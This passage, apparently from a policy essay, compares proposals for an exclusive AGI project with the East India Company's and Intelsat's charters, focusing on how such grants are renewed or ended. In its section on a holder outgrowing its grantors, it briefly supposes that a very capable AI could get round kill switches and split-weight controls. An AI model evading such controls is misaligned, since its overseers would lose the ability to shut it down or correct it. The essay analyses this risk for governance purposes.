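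The project was supposed to put safety before speed by starting with models no more capable than existing ones and stopping if it could not prove them safe. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to the ban and what laws would enforce it, and they give no voting rules or procedure for closing the project. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals from the same month, repeated the idea of an exclusive mandate backed by a global cap on computing power.

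*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares proposals for an AI monopoly with the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch Plans, 1946 American proposals to put atomic energy under an international authority. Those plans failed, as did earlier attempts to put aviation under international control, according to the review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026).

### Intelsat and its renegotiation

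Intelsat did succeed, and its members renegotiated its terms after a few years. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and new members could not reduce its share below 50.5 per cent. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of other members with 12.5 per cent of the votes. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so if they sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it.

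In return for the Europeans accepting these terms, the interim agreements required the United States to call a conference on permanent ones. Talks began in February 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share of the vote at 40 per cent, created a procedure for setting up separate systems, and took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and it became a private company in 2001.

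MacAskill and Hadshar explain that all sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States gave up later influence in exchange for early control. They accept that it might refuse the same bargain over AGI if it expected its lead to grow. This is a serious difficulty, because a country that had just led the development of AGI would have far more to lose in a renegotiation than the United States had in 1969.

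MacAskill's draft treaty also has two stages. Members would replace the interim terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. Without AGI, the interim terms would last until 2045, about nineteen years after the plan's publication and close to the twenty years Congress gave each of its national banks. The draft has no provision for what happens if members fail to agree on permanent terms. The exclusive right might then lapse, as the First Bank's charter did in 1811, or continue indefinitely, as the Bank of England's did.

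The nine founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the votes. Amending the treaty would take two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any change.

The United States might even be able to change the treaty alone. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the equity but would have no votes. If they bought all of it, and the project counted only voting equity, the American share would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions also require the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty omits that condition. MacAskill warns that the specifics are almost certainly wrong, and the omission looks like an oversight, but it would determine who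 controlled the project's future.

### Bostrom's licensed company

Bostrom prefers to rely on company law and property rights because they already exist and investors trust them. In his single-firm version, the host government, most likely the United States, could refuse licences to competitors, restrict their access to chips, or waive competition law so that the chosen firm could buy them out. It could also stop the firm from selling unsafe products, and halt work on more advanced models until the firm met safety standards.

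In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. The company would make seizure harder by placing data centres and other assets abroad. Foreign governments could hold shares and might therefore feel less need to race against the company.

Bostrom intends his plan for the period before full superintelligence, and he expects that people will later see more clearly what should replace it. He does not explain who would decide that the period was over. The government's promises to investors would make that decision harder to carry out, because shareholders could call losing the licence the kind of confiscation the government had promised to avoid.

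### Published comparisons with the East India Company

Several writers have compared technology companies with the East India Company, mainly to warn that private firms are taking on the powers of governments. The most detailed comparison, *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026), is about rocket companies. This working paper from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy argues that governments hesitate to restrain a dominant company when they are competing with a foreign power. It says that they come to depend on the company, and that reform happens only after a crisis, at high cost.

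The paper supports its argument with figures on market concentration. SpaceX's share of all mass launched into orbit rose from below 10 per cent in 2014 to nearly 80 per cent in 2025. For the chartered companies, the paper uses the tonnage of ships sailing to Asia round the Cape of Good Hope. These figures show that both markets were concentrated, but the claim about late reform rests on a few historical cases. The paper acknowledges that space has no population to conquer or tax, and suggests that its argument may also apply to AI.

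Marcuzzi and Terzi describe charter renewal as a regular opportunity for the state to extract concessions, and recommend that governments use their contracts with space companies in the same way. This is a reasonable lesson, although the British government got much more when it demanded a loan in advance than when it accepted promises of future payments.

The Act of 1813 is also cited as an example of reform that came too late to be easy, but it is a weak one. Parliament opened the India trade at the end of a charter term, without compensating the shareholders, when the trade was earning the East India Company very little. The rescue of 1773 and the rebellion of 1857 are much better examples.

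*The Invisible Charter*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, compares AI laboratories to chartered companies. It argues that countries which cannot inspect, copy or refuse foreign AI systems will gradually lose control over their own rules, a process it likens to the East India Company's move from trade to government. The abstract presents a model of this process and proposes "exit guarantees", but does not mention charter renewal. The guarantees would help a country stop depending on a laboratory, but would not set a date when anyone could end the laboratory's rights.

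The political scientist Allison Stanger calls the leading laboratories "the AI Raj". In a 2025 essay, summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), she compared the East India Company's gradual colonisation of India with the rapid spread of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, through American public life. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) argues that a few private firms are writing the rules of a new political system. In a passage quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), she writes that the Company taxed and governed millions "before the Crown stepped in". The passage leaves out the long period in which Parliament supervised the Company and reduced its powers at successive renewals.

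Watson (2026), in *Reining in Big Tech Corporations*, makes the legal argument that states are entitled to regulate what corporations become because states create them and give them lasting life and locked-in capital. Her evidence is the development of company law, including the permanent capital that the East India Company received in 1657. Her short history of the Company does not cover its renewals. *Silicon Sovereigns* makes the comparison in passing and claims that the Company controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century. This is hard to believe, since by 1829–30 private merchants were outselling the Company even at Canton.

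Most of these writers ignore renewal because today's AI companies have no exclusive grant for a government to renew or let lapse. An exclusive AGI project would resemble the old chartered companies more closely, although several differences would remain.

### Many grantors

Parliament could end the East India Company's monopoly on its own, but a treaty project would have many grantors, which could make it much harder to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) quotes the relevant rules from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The parties can end a treaty at any time if they all agree. If the treaty has no clause on termination or withdrawal, a party usually cannot withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so.

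Neither MAGIC nor the Intelsat for AGI draft has such a clause. Either project would therefore continue by default, and a single member could block an agreement to end it. Under the Intelsat draft, members might get around that member's objection by amending the treaty, but only with American support.

Finke surveyed major arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty. The agreements mostly set rules for how individual countries can leave. Such rules would work poorly for a project with shared equipment. Half of the computing power in MacAskill's plan would be in the United States, so an American withdrawal could turn the international project into a national one.

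The best reply to this objection is Intelsat, whose members replaced their agreement without breaking up. The seven Dutch provinces also renewed their East India Company's charter for almost two centuries, though partly by giving potential opponents seats on its board. Both examples show that many grantors can agree to continue an arrangement, but they give less reason to think that many grantors could agree to end one. The objection does not apply to Bostrom's single firm, which would need a licence from only one government.

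### Rivals who cannot learn the business

When the old monopolies ended, competitors were ready to take over their business. Private merchants already traded at Canton, and state banks could hold the U.S. government's deposits. Many of these competitors had lobbied to end the monopolies.

MAGIC would try to stop such rivals from emerging. Nobody else would be allowed to train a large model, and its scientists would sign agreements not to work on similar projects after they left. After twenty years, there might be few outsiders with enough experience to replace the project or even judge its work, whereas the legislators who questioned the East India Company could hear from merchants who knew the trade.

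MacAskill's plan partly avoids this problem by contracting development to one or more existing companies, as Intelsat did with its satellites. The companies would keep their skilled staff, and could campaign for a more open market when the interim terms were due to be replaced. But if only one company won the contract, the others would still fall behind.

Excluded companies would probably lobby even if they could not build the most advanced systems. Finke, writing about a general limit on AI training, warns that a fixed expiry date would let interested groups concentrate their influence around that date. Developers could also prepare for the limit to end. An AGI monopoly with a known end date would face the same two problems.

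The lack of a successor also matters less if the aim is to prevent competition altogether. Ending the East India Company's monopoly opened the trade to others, but governments could end an AGI project's permission to build while still banning everyone else from building. That would need two separate legal decisions, and none of the proposals explains how they would fit together.

An exclusive project may also be unable to keep rivals out for long. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. Hausenloy and colleagues expected this problem and proposed lowering the limit on training runs over time. But a lower limit would be harder to enforce because it would cover many more computers and users. The East India Company similarly found it harder to stop interlopers as more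 merchants entered the trade.

### A holder that outgrows its grantors

The East India Company had a large army in India, but its directors, shareholders and much of its money were in London, where they were subject to Parliament's laws. It also repeatedly needed Parliament's help to pay its debts. A body that controlled AGI might not stay dependent in this way. MacAskill thinks that countries outside the leading project risk "total disempowerment", and Bostrom worries that AGI could help someone carry out a coup by automating police, propaganda and military work.

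Both respond with technical controls. In MacAskill's plan, the leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that could turn off the data centres. The project would also encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founders. Two-thirds of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could use the weights, so any four could block their use.

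These controls are stronger than anything Parliament had over the East India Company's army. But MacAskill and Bostrom designed them mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project, and they might work less well against the project itself. A very capable AI system could get around them, or help its managers do so. Governments might also hesitate to use a switch if their economies depended on the system.

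Marcuzzi and Terzi give a recent example of this kind of dependence. When President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts, its chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to retire the Dragon capsule, which would have cut the American government off from the International Space Station. The government could legally cancel the contracts, but doing so would have hurt the government too.

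Bostrom wants political and business leaders to own shares so that they will oppose any seizure of the company, but owning shares would also give them a reason to oppose ending its licence. About 40 per cent of British members of Parliament owned East India Company shares, according to a historian's essay quoted by Common Dreams, while Marcuzzi and Terzi cite a figure of nearly a quarter. On either figure, many of the people deciding the Company's future had money in it. Parliament still took away its monopolies, so share ownership did not make reform impossible, but those reforms came after two centuries of renewals.

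### Twenty-year terms and a seven-month lead

Madison's 1791 objection to a twenty-year term would apply more strongly to AI. In July 2026 Finke put the gap between the best American models and China's at about seven months. A twenty-year charter would last about thirty-four times as long as that gap, and even the three years' notice that Parliament had to give the East India Company would last about five times as long.

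The proposals show how quickly a fixed rule can become outdated. The MAGIC paper of October 2023 proposed limiting training runs to 10²⁴ operations, while MacAskill's plan of January 2026 put the limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷. The plans have different aims, so the difference is not a precise measure of progress. But if governments had written the first limit into a twenty-year charter, it would have looked far too strict to MacAskill a little over two years later.

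A shorter notice period would help. Finke recommends four months for a country that wants to withdraw from an agreement limiting AI, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took that long. With longer notice, a country outside the agreement could build one and catch up while the members were still waiting to leave. Four months is short for an international agreement, but more than a quarter of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods at least as short.

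Short terms also have a drawback, as ministers objected in 1833, because the parties would spend more of their time negotiating. Intelsat's permanent agreements took four years to negotiate and bring into force, which is about seven times the current American lead over China in AI. If talks moved at the same pace, MacAskill's five-year deadline after AGI would leave little time to spare, and the technology could change completely during the talks.

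The term could also end with an event. MacAskill ties it to the arrival of AGI, and Finke considers conditions such as an expert consensus that AI development has become safe. Such conditions could follow progress better than a calendar date. But they are harder to verify than a date such as 4 March 1811, when the First Bank of the United States' charter expired. The experts would probably also need information from the project whose privileges depended on their answer.

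### Handing over the asset or shutting it down

The East India Company could transfer its ships, warehouses and territories to the Crown, and then it no longer had them. But anyone with access to a trained model's weights can copy them, so a government that took over an AGI project could not easily be sure that the old managers had kept no copy. Releasing the weights to the public would be even harder to reverse.

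Splitting the encrypted weights among several countries reduces this risk as long as nobody has ever assembled a complete copy outside the project. It would do less to stop staff from spreading what they had learned. MAGIC would rely on secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison, but these agreements would also make it harder to pass the work on to a legitimate successor.

An AGI project could be easier to shut down than the Company's government in India was. If its systems were not yet in wide use, governments could stop its work without finding a replacement. They could use a mechanism that Bostrom proposes for protecting foreign investors, in which data centres would run only while they received signed messages from a required number of countries.

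This works like a fixed-date expiry, except that the term could be days or weeks rather than decades. But once hospitals, banks and armies relied on the system, stopping it would cause immediate harm, and the countries would be under great pressure to keep signing. Borrowers put similar pressure on Congress when the Second Bank called in its loans, and many more people and institutions could depend on an AGI project.
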